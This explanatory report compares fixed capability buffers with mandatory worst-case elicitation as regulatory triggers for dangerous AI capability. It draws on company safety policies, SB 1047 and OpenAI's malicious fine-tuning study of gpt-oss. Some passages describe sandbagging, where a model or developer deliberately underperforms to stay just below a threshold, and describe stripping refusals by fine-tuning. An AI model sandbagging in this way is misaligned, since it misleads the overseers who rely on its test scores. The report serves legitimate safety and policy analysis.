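# Fixed capability buffers and mandated worst-case elicitation as regulatory answers to hidden AI capability

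## Why can a test understate what a model can do?

Some laws and company policies require a developer to guard an AI model better, restrict access to it, or withhold it once it reaches a stated level of skill at, say, helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. People test models to find out whether they have reached that level, but the results depend a good deal on how hard the testers try, and a model can often do more than it does in the test.

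A regulator can allow for this in two ways. It can use a fixed capability buffer, so that legal duties begin at a score a set distance below the level it considers dangerous. Or it can keep the threshold at the dangerous level and require worst-case elicitation. The developer must then push the model as far as a determined and well-resourced adversary would, and the law applies to the resulting score.

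### Capability thresholds as triggers

A capability threshold is the level that triggers the duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies then published. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is fairly typical. A model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools.

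*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nobody needs to run a test to apply this rule, but it is only a rough guide because it measures what went into the model and not what people can get out of it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

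The Act's Code of Practice relies on tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the law. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both texts let developers set their own thresholds, and how well those thresholds work depends on the quality of the tests used to assess the model.

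Those tests differ a lot in cost and in what they can prove. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a range of them in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice. In the cheapest, testers compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that its developer already considers safe. In the most expensive, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model helped.

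### What elicitation involves

A model rarely performs at its best when given only a bare question. Elicitation is the work of getting it to show what it can do, mostly by simple means. Testers can word the prompt so that the model plans ahead or splits the task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line or a web browser. They can add scaffolding, which is software that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, carries it out and feeds back the result, often with some form of memory or several copies sharing the work. They can also use more computation when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or by generating several answers and keeping the best one. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers most of these techniques and cites research that found gains comparable to those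 from using five to twenty times as much training computation.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The testers continue its training on more examples, either to remove refusals or to sharpen the skill under test. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a weapons test may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes "low-refusal" versions that developers keep for testing only. The reasoning is that even attackers with modest resources can get round refusals with basic fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying).

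How much these elicitation methods add depends on how the model has already been trained. In an early experiment, METR (2024) ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 small tasks, mostly in coding, computer administration and question answering. The model completed about 5% of them after its main training alone, and about 30% after further training by OpenAI, with the same simple scaffolding. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose among eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance on that number of tasks. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act on its own, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. These models are old, and METR could fine-tune them only through OpenAI's restricted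 public service. METR also found that two popular scaffolding programs did noticeably worse than its simplest one with the same model, and this result still holds up as evidence that testers can easily lower a score by accident.

### Three sources of hidden capability

The most obvious reason a test can understate what a model can do is that the testers put too little effort into it. METR's guidelines for testers (2024) separate real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, from spurious ones. For example, the software might cut off half the instructions, or the model might submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Spurious failures can lower a score substantially, and a competent person can fix them quickly, so an adversary can too.

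Scaffolding can have a large effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the test) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, used for the lower score, gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness, used for the higher score, relies on features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to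 the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping them.

The two headline scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the Provider Adapter score was 98.6%, against 62.7% on the Standard harness. At the low setting, the scores were 98.0% and 17.5%. Going from low effort to maximum added 45 points on the Standard harness and less than one point on the Provider Adapter. A tester who used maximum reasoning effort but left the memory unchanged would still have scored 36 points lower, and would have paid about $26,000 for the run, compared with about $17,000 for the better one.

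Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game more or less afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is a developer's account of its own product, though ARC Prize's later figures for Astra point the same way. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the low score understated what ordinary customers could get from the model, let alone what a determined adversary could.

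ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning benchmark, not a test of dangerous capability, so nobody can infer from it how far a weapons test would understate what a model can do. ARC Prize has a sound reason for using the Standard harness, since identical conditions make comparisons between companies fair. But a regulator who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need a fair comparison. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report such results, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

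Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a different problem because the low score is intended. The developer may be responsible, as in METR's example of a developer that adjusts a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying skill. The model itself may also hold back, which the EU Code tells signatories to guard against. How well testers can detect this is an empirical question. With sandbagging, unlike ordinary carelessness, there is reason to expect larger errors near the threshold than far from it, because a low score is useful when it keeps the model just under the threshold.

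Even an honest and thorough test can only use the techniques that exist at the time. Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones, and that outside users often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. A result that was correct when the test was run can therefore come to understate what the model can do.

### Two rules in symbols

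Five quantities, all on a single scale of capability, make the comparison exact. The single scale is a simplification, because a real assessment combines several tests with expert judgement.

- R, the red line, is the level of capability at which a model is dangerous enough to call for the duties.
- S, the ordinary score, is the result of a test with the developer's normal effort.
- E, the elicited score, is the result after the elicitation that the rule demands.
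- C, the present ceiling, is the best result that the relevant actors could get from the model today. Nobody can observe it directly.
- F, the later ceiling, is the best result that they could get by the end of the period that the regulatory decision covers.

Normally S is the lowest of the four model figures, followed by E, C and F. (E can overshoot C if the developer uses means that no relevant actor has.) The difference between C and a measured score is the elicitation gap. The whole distance that an ordinary test leaves open then breaks into three parts:

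F − S = (E − S) + (C − E) + (F − C)

The difference E − S is what the extra work recovers. C − E is what that work still misses today, either because the testers lack skill or because they failed to undo sandbagging. F − C is what later techniques add.

The regulator would like to impose duties on every model whose later ceiling reaches the red line, and on no others. It cannot see F when it decides, so it has to use a rule based on something it can measure. Under the buffer rule, with a buffer of size b, the duties apply if

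S ≥ R − b

and under the elicitation rule they apply if

E ≥ R.

The buffer rule is certain to catch a dangerous model only if b is at least F − S. If F reaches R, then S is at least R − (F − S), so a buffer of F − S or more ensures that S reaches the trigger. With a smaller buffer, the rule can miss some dangerous models. The elicitation rule has less to cover, because the testing has already recovered E − S, but it makes no allowance for the remaining gap, F − E. It does not catch a model with an elicited score just below R, however little more the model would need to reach R.

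An invented example shows how both rules can fail. If R is 70 and b is 15, the buffer rule takes effect at an ordinary score of 55.

| | S | E | C | F | Reaches R = 70 later? | Buffer rule (S ≥ 55) | Elicitation rule (E ≥ 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 62 | 72 | Yes | No duties: a miss | No duties: a miss |
| Model B | 56 | 57 | 58 | 60 | No | Duties: a false alarm | No duties: correct |

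Model A can do much more than an ordinary test shows. It scores 50, which is below the trigger, so the regulator lets it through, and it crosses the danger level within the period. Model B can do almost nothing beyond what the test shows. It scores 56 and takes on the full set of duties, but it never comes within ten points of the danger level.

A bigger buffer would not solve this problem. Catching A would take a b of 20, and any buffer that catches A also catches B, because S ranks the harmless model B above the dangerous model A. No choice of b can reverse that order. The elicited score E does rank them correctly, with A at 60 and B at 57, which is why a combined rule that applies a smaller margin to E is attractive.

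But the elicitation rule alone also clears A. Even a test that measured A's present ceiling exactly would have returned 62, so better testing would not have changed the outcome. Ten of the twelve points between A's elicited score and its later ceiling come from techniques that nobody had on the day of the test.

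## How does a fixed buffer work, and how large should it be?

To apply a fixed buffer, a regulator chooses a scale of capability, places the red line on it, and subtracts the buffer to get the trigger. The regulator then tests the model and compares its score with the trigger. The subtraction and comparison are trivial, but choosing the scale and placing the red line are hard, and nobody can say whether a buffer is large or small until both are done.

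### From a multiple of compute to a test score

A buffer can be a number of points on a test, as it was for models A and B, or a multiple of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is a useful common unit because models generally improve as it grows, so a developer can state one buffer for chemistry, hacking and everything else.

If models become dangerous at a compute level of K, a sixfold buffer puts the trigger at K/6. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction, so this is the same rule as S ≥ R − b. But a compute figure doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, and someone still has to work out what a model at K/6 would score on the actual test. Suppose that the score rises by m points with every tenfold increase in compute. A buffer of factor k is then worth

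b = m × log₁₀ k

points. If m is 20, a sixfold buffer comes to 15.6 points, close to the 15 in the invented example. If m is 50, it comes to 39. If more compute doesn't raise the score at all, the buffer is worth nothing on that test, whatever the factor.

The same increase in compute raises scores more on some real benchmarks than on others. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve finished models and converted the gains in score into equivalent increases in compute. On one set of mathematics problems, about 200 times as much compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. On a test of question answering, about ten times as much raised it by 15 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a sixfold buffer corresponds to about 7 points on the first test and 12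 on the second. The straight line is a guess from two data points on each test, and it must fail near 0% and 100%, where scores flatten out.

The regulator also has to know K, which means estimating the compute behind a dangerous model before anyone has built one.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, Claude's developer Anthropic aimed for a "safety buffer" of 6x in effective compute (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods, so it counts better techniques as well as bigger training runs.

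The stated reason for the buffer concerned training schedules more than hidden capability. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and a serious test in the middle of training is slow because it probably requires fine-tuning. A model could therefore exceed a danger level before anyone noticed. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and made the buffer larger than this interval, so that training could safely continue during the tests.

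That leaves very little of the buffer for anything else. A model that falls just short of the trigger at one test can be at almost four times the trigger by the next, and the red line is at six times. In the worst case, a factor of only 1.5 remains for whatever the test missed or somebody invents later. On a test with 20 points per tenfold increase, that is 3.5 points.

Anthropic relied mainly on other commitments to deal with hidden capability. It promised to test with something close to its best elicitation techniques. It also treated a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget would make it so. But it thought that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't need to withdraw a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. It also suggested that more dangerous levels might need a larger buffer, to allow for how quickly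 elicitation techniques improve.

Anthropic then had to turn the factor of six into a test. For autonomous capabilities, it proposed tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as secretly altering another language model so that it insults anyone who asks for its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. The first rule adds a generous margin of its own, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of passing a task. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to a much higher one without difficulty.

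Anthropic described the 50% mark as conservative and said the mark implemented the buffer, but Anthropic gave no calculation linking half the tasks to a factor of six. Elsewhere in the document, it used the same mark to define the dangerous capability. A reader can't tell from this how far apart the trigger and the red line were supposed to be, or whether there was any gap between them on this test.

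### Is a factor of six enough?

Davidson and colleagues give the best available sense of scale, although their evidence is old. They studied post-training enhancements, which improve a model without repeating its main training, and expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain. To calculate this gain, they estimated how much training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model's score, then divided that by the compute that actually went into the model.

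Davidson and colleagues drew on published papers and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. In one paper, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) produced 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second fine-tuned model picked the most promising. This combination beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26. Where the papers contained no such pair, Davidson and colleagues sometimes interpolated. For example, another technique added 8 points on a test where 200 times the compute had added 20, so they estimated its gain as 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8.

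Most of the surveyed enhancements improved the model as much as multiplying its training compute by more than five would, and some by more than twenty. They were cheap to set up, although some made the model much more expensive to run.

| Enhancement | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Trains the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
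| Chain of thought | Asks the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS agent | Tries out many sequences of actions and learns from the failures | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Verification | Picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| AlphaCode selection | Chooses among thousands of candidate programs | About 6 in programming | About 0.45% | Under 2 times |
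| Data cleaning | Trains the model further on carefully prepared scientific papers | About 5 in general science, over 67 in hard mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Every technique with a reported figure reached a factor of about six or more on at least one benchmark. So a single new technique introduced after the test could use up a sixfold buffer in the skill it improves, even without further training. If training has already used up a factor of four, nearly all of these techniques would exceed what remains.

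The reported gains are weak grounds for choosing a twentyfold buffer. The largest are often the least trustworthy, because a compute-equivalent gain becomes enormous wherever extra compute barely helps. For one combination of techniques, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues took as a sign that the method had failed. They also thought they had overestimated the gain from chain of thought, because the large model in that comparison had not had enough training for its size, and a different family of models gave much lower figures. Researchers also tend to publish results from the benchmarks on which their technique does best. Many gains apply only to certain tasks, so teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, does not make it better at biology.

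Combining techniques adds another uncertainty. If two fivefold gains were independent, they would multiply to a 25-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several techniques are applied to the same task, but they had too little data to check.

Another limitation is that the review appeared in 2023, before developers began spending heavily on training models to reason at length before they answer. Its chain-of-thought figures measure the effect of rewording the prompt, so they can't show what today's reasoning training adds or what remains to be gained on top of it. Later evidence on the remaining gains is mixed. METR found little left to gain in a model that its developer had already fine-tuned well, while Astra gained a great deal from a better harness.

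How large a buffer must be also depends on how good the test is. The sixfold buffer was meant for elicited scores, which should already include much of the gain from the techniques in the table, so it is fairer to compare the buffer with gains from future techniques. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best available enhancements and adding a buffer on top. They added that the buffer could be smaller where a developer monitors how customers use the model and can stop risky modifications.

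### Why Anthropic gave up the number

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because new research can make specific methods obsolete and because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require". Instead, the company committed to matching the effort it expected from adversaries and to estimating informally how further training and research would change the results. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because such tests might miss new risks or be triggered too early.

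A less noticed change in the same revision matters at least as much for buffer design. Anthropic had originally treated certain autonomous capabilities as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It decided that capabilities at that level did not require those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. This amounts to concluding that R was in the wrong place. No choice of b can correct for that, and an error in R can easily be larger than the difference between a fivefold and a tenfold buffer.

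Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, goes further in the same direction. Anthropic says it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, but admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It suggests that the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such an argument and whether the argument is adequate.

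Anthropic's reasons are honest, and the evidence from Davidson and colleagues supports them, because nobody could have derived a factor of six from figures that range from 5 to over 1,000. But those reasons suit a company that wants to keep its methods up to date. A regulator has to tell many developers in advance what will trigger the law, so waiting to decide would work poorly.

### Buffers without a number

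Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept a buffer but no longer gave it a number. A model could keep the lower set of safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. The company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. The company also left headroom for the possibility that someone would steal the model, or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, in the months after the test. It did not specify how much headroom, because it found these effects very difficult to estimate. For the same reason, it measured progress in elicitation by calendar time and called for a new assessment after six months' worth of new methods.

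If Anthropic could not make the case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. It expected that this might go on for a substantial period, with models that nobody could show to be close to the line but for which the company could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. This is a precautionary designation, and it works as a buffer whose width depends on the evidence. Let U be the highest capability that the developer cannot exclude. The duties apply if

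U ≥ R

and the buffer is in effect the distance U − S, which shrinks as the evidence improves.

This has an advantage over a fixed distance. Suppose careful testing shows that model B will not score above 62, while nobody can rule out a score of 75 for model A. With the red line at 70, A faces heavier duties and B does not, even though B has the higher ordinary score. The rule also gives the developer a reason to test well, since uncertainty can lead to heavier duties. The weakness is that somebody has to settle U, and under this policy the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. A developer that is short of time has a reason to accept weak evidence for a low U, which makes the buffer narrower.

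Google DeepMind ties its buffer to the rate of progress. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the current version of its protocols for severe risks, which are built around Critical Capability Levels. The company has described "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach such a level before the next round of tests. It allowed itself to test more often, or to move the threshold, if progress became so fast that the "safety buffer" was no longer adequate. If capability rises by v points a month and the tests are T months apart, the buffer must be at least v × T points. At two points a month and six months between tests, that is 12 points. If the rate of progress doubles, the company must double the buffer or halve the interval.

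Sizing a buffer this way is better founded than picking a round number, because both quantities can be measured. It assumes that recent progress predicts progress over the next few months, which is least true when a new technique produces a jump. The company also tries to give the model suitable scaffolding for the tests, so that the alert threshold applies to a better measure of capability than its score without scaffolding.

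Google DeepMind (2025) said it continues to apply safeguards before models reach the critical levels, and in April 2026 it added in some domains a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new levels as an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind also keeps revising the framework, and lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

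Moving the red line has the same effect as changing the buffer, and outsiders find it harder to notice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also found that Google DeepMind had changed one threshold for automated AI research between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 set the threshold at a substantial acceleration over the rates of 2020 to 2024, giving a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 refers instead to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". A buffer below the version 3.0 threshold has no definite position, even if the company states the buffer's width exactly. The grades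 involve judgement and cover companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

### Is a fixed number arbitrary?

Covering model A's whole gap would require a b of 22, which puts the trigger at 48. That catches A, but also the harmless B and every other model that scores between 48 and 70, whether or not anyone could improve it. A gap of 22 points is plausible, because on a test where a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, it is equivalent to using about 13 times as much compute, well within the range that Davidson and colleagues found for single enhancements.

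A regulator could base b on the share of models it is willing to miss. The buffer rule can miss a model only if the gap F − S is larger than b, so the share of models it misses can't exceed the share with a gap larger than b. To miss at most one tested model in twenty, the regulator could set b so that 95% of gaps are smaller. This would require a record of past models, with each model's first test score and the best score anyone later got from it.

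Companies have done little to prepare for such a record. Stelling and colleagues graded seven of the twelve at 10% or less on accounting for post-training gains. Microsoft did better, committing to re-evaluate its models at least every six months for this purpose. Even a good record would describe old models, and the calculation assumes that the next model's gap comes from the same distribution. Sandbagging breaks that assumption, because a developer or a model that knows the trigger is 48 can aim for 47, making the gap as large as needed to stay below the trigger.

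Despite these problems, a fixed buffer has three advantages. A regulator can apply it to an ordinary test, so a small developer doesn't need to build a team of expert attackers. It also works when nobody knows why a test understated the model's capability. Worst-case elicitation is limited to the techniques testers think to try, while a 15-point buffer covers up to 15 points of missing capability, whether the cause was a bad prompt, a refusal or a technique that nobody had yet invented. Finally, a buffer gives the developer time to prepare safeguards before the model needs them.

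Other numbers in this field are also chosen by convention, such as the EU's figure of 10^25 operations. The consequences of crossing the trigger matter more than how the number was chosen. If crossing it brings the full set of duties, a wide buffer places a heavy burden on the developers of models like B, and developers will dispute every point. If it brings only closer testing and lighter safeguards, an error of ten points does far less harm. Anthropic's current policy leaves room for this lighter approach. It suggests that it might make sense to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding versions of the same measures.

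## What must a worst-case elicitation rule require?

The strictness of a worst-case elicitation rule depends on how the law describes the required testing. It is too vague to tell developers to test a model as a determined adversary would, because two honest developers could follow that instruction and report very different scores for the same model.

The law would have to settle at least seven things:

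- who the adversary is, meaning how skilled, with what data and with how much money;
- whether the tested version of the model may still refuse requests;
- how much further training it gets in the dangerous subject;
- which tools and scaffolding it can use;
- how much computation it can spend on a task, including how many attempts it gets;
- when the developer may stop trying to improve it;
- which tests count, and what result on them amounts to reaching the red line.

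### Why the worst case needs a budget

A worst-case elicitation rule must limit the adversary's budget, because with enough money anyone can turn any model into a dangerous one. In the extreme case, the adversary discards the original model and trains a better one from scratch. Without a limit, the rule would classify every model as dangerous, however weak, and the result would depend on the adversary's wealth rather than on the model.

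The present ceiling C therefore has to be a function of a budget B. Let D be the cost of building something at the red line without using the model. Once B reaches D, C(B) is at least R for every model, and the test can no longer distinguish between models. If B is below D, the test shows whether the model brings the red line within reach of people who couldn't otherwise afford it. Suppose that D is $200 million, and that pushing model X to the red line costs $3 million while pushing model Y there costs $150 million. A test with a $5 million budget would flag X but not Y. A test with a $160 million budget would flag both, although Y saves an attacker only a quarter of the cost.

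California's legislators faced this problem in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty weapons and similarly severe harms. An early version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), offered a "limited duty exemption" to a developer that could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after fine-tuning or other later modifications. Early drafts also had no workable way to distinguish a modified copy from a new model, so a developer might have been responsible for a version that somebody else had put far more computation into.

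Later drafts added that line. By July, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained, a fine-tuned copy still counted as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations. In August the bill's author added a cost threshold. According to Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who used less than $10 million of computing power to fine-tune an existing model would have no obligations, and no agency could change that figure. As the blogger Zvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer is responsible for fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, and whoever does the fine-tuning is responsible for anything more expensive. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi rejects ending the developer's responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tunes the model at all. He thinks this would come close to having no rules for open models,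 since developers can easily add safeguards that are trivial to undo.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is less clear than these summaries. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excludes cheap fine-tuning, which the drafters probably meant to include because the original developer was supposed to be responsible for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to decide how to read the definition.

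The bill's $10 million figure divided responsibility between companies and did not set a test budget, but the two amounts should match. If the original developer is responsible for modifications costing up to $10 million but tests only what an adversary could do with $2 million, modifications costing between those amounts go untested. The bill did require the developer to explain in detail how its testing procedure assessed later modifications, including fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards, but it left the design of that procedure to the developer.

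The unit used to set the adversary's budget also matters. As computing gets cheaper, a budget in dollars buys more operations every year, so the simulated adversary grows stronger without any change to the law, while a budget in operations stays fixed. Anthropic's early limit was 1% of the training budget, which gives the adversary $10 million against a model that cost $1 billion but only $50,000 against one that cost $5 million. A real attacker's budget doesn't shrink because the model was cheaper to train.

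A worst-case test must also count fine-tuning done by others, because an attacker can start from a model they have already improved and pay nothing for their work. The August amendments instead imposed obligations only on someone who personally did the full $10 million of fine-tuning, which protected people who picked up an open model with an unknown history.

### The adversary in the gpt-oss study

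OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers took a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. METR (2025) was among the outside reviewers of the method.

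Their imagined adversary has technical expertise, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. It also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It can't build a comparable model from scratch, so B stays below D. Its whole budget is also under SB 1047's $10 million threshold, below which the original developer would have been responsible.

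Wallace and colleagues used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Few groups with a few million dollars have anything comparable, so the test is stricter than its budget alone suggests. A small developer with weaker software, following the same rule on the same budget, would probably report a lower E for the same model. A law that sets a budget but no standard of skill would therefore be most lenient on the least skilled developers.

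Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. With some adjustment, this did not harm its general abilities. They then made two specialised versions.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist data, some of it prepared with experts. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), so they added training material for that skill.

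For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player looks for weaknesses in a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training and used them only for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions, because if a model looks up the answer, its score is weak evidence of its skill.

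### Biology before and after

The four biology tests cover different kinds of knowledge. One has long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test protocol debugging, the first with published protocols and the second with unpublished ones that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work.

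The percentage scores below come from Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary of the study. The expert figures come from the study itself and from the model card, OpenAI's public description of the model.

| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | With browsing | With biology training too | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | About 20 |
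| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 42 (median), 54 (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the changes. One conflicts with the study, in which the fine-tuned model scores one point above o3 on tacit knowledge.

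On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Removing the refusals accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points it gained. An ordinary test would have shown no capability in a model that scored about three times the expert figure without its refusals. On the other three tests, where refusals were rare, all the elicitation work together added between 1.7 and 7.7 points, and most of the largest gain came from browsing.

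With the same model, team and budget, E − S was 71.5 points on one test and 1.7 on another, so a fixed buffer of 15 points would have been far too small for the first and far too large for the second. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by requiring a version of the model that doesn't refuse and applying the buffer to that version's score. Producing that version is also one of the cheaper steps in the process.

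The extra training didn't always help. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. In the Paper Notes figures, the model scored 42.2% on virology troubleshooting with its refusals removed, 38.2% with browsing added, and 36.4% with biology training added too. That test had only 101 questions, so chance may explain some of the drop. But a rule should still define E as the best score from any version the developer produced, since the most heavily modified version may not be the strongest.

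Pooling answers didn't help either. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question independently and took the most common answer. On tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the score stayed flat as the number of copies grew. Voting corrects random errors, so the flat score suggests that the copies mostly shared the same gaps. Adding more copies would have made the test more expensive without raising E.

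### What it took to stay below the line

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The conclusion for biology relies on two comparisons.

The first comparison is with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all of the internal biology tests except tacit knowledge, and about as well on SecureBio's tests. A model no better than o3 must also be below High, but only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. Even then, o3 may have been only slightly below High, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

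The second comparison is with human experts, and its outcome depends on which tests are used. The fine-tuned model far exceeded the expert figure on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus answer. It fell well short in debugging protocols, scoring 28.2% against an expert median of 42% on ProtocolQA, and 25.7% against 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. gpt-oss would therefore have crossed a legal red line set at matching experts on any of the tests, but not one set at matching them on all.

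Debugging gets so much weight because someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to deal with experiments that go wrong, and fluent answers to written questions don't show that a model could help with that. But a developer can make the same kind of argument after seeing the scores. One of the outside reviewers recommended removing ProtocolQA from the threshold decision because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap. Whichever view is right, a law would need to settle which tests count and how to combine them before the developer runs them.

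### Cybersecurity and the number of attempts

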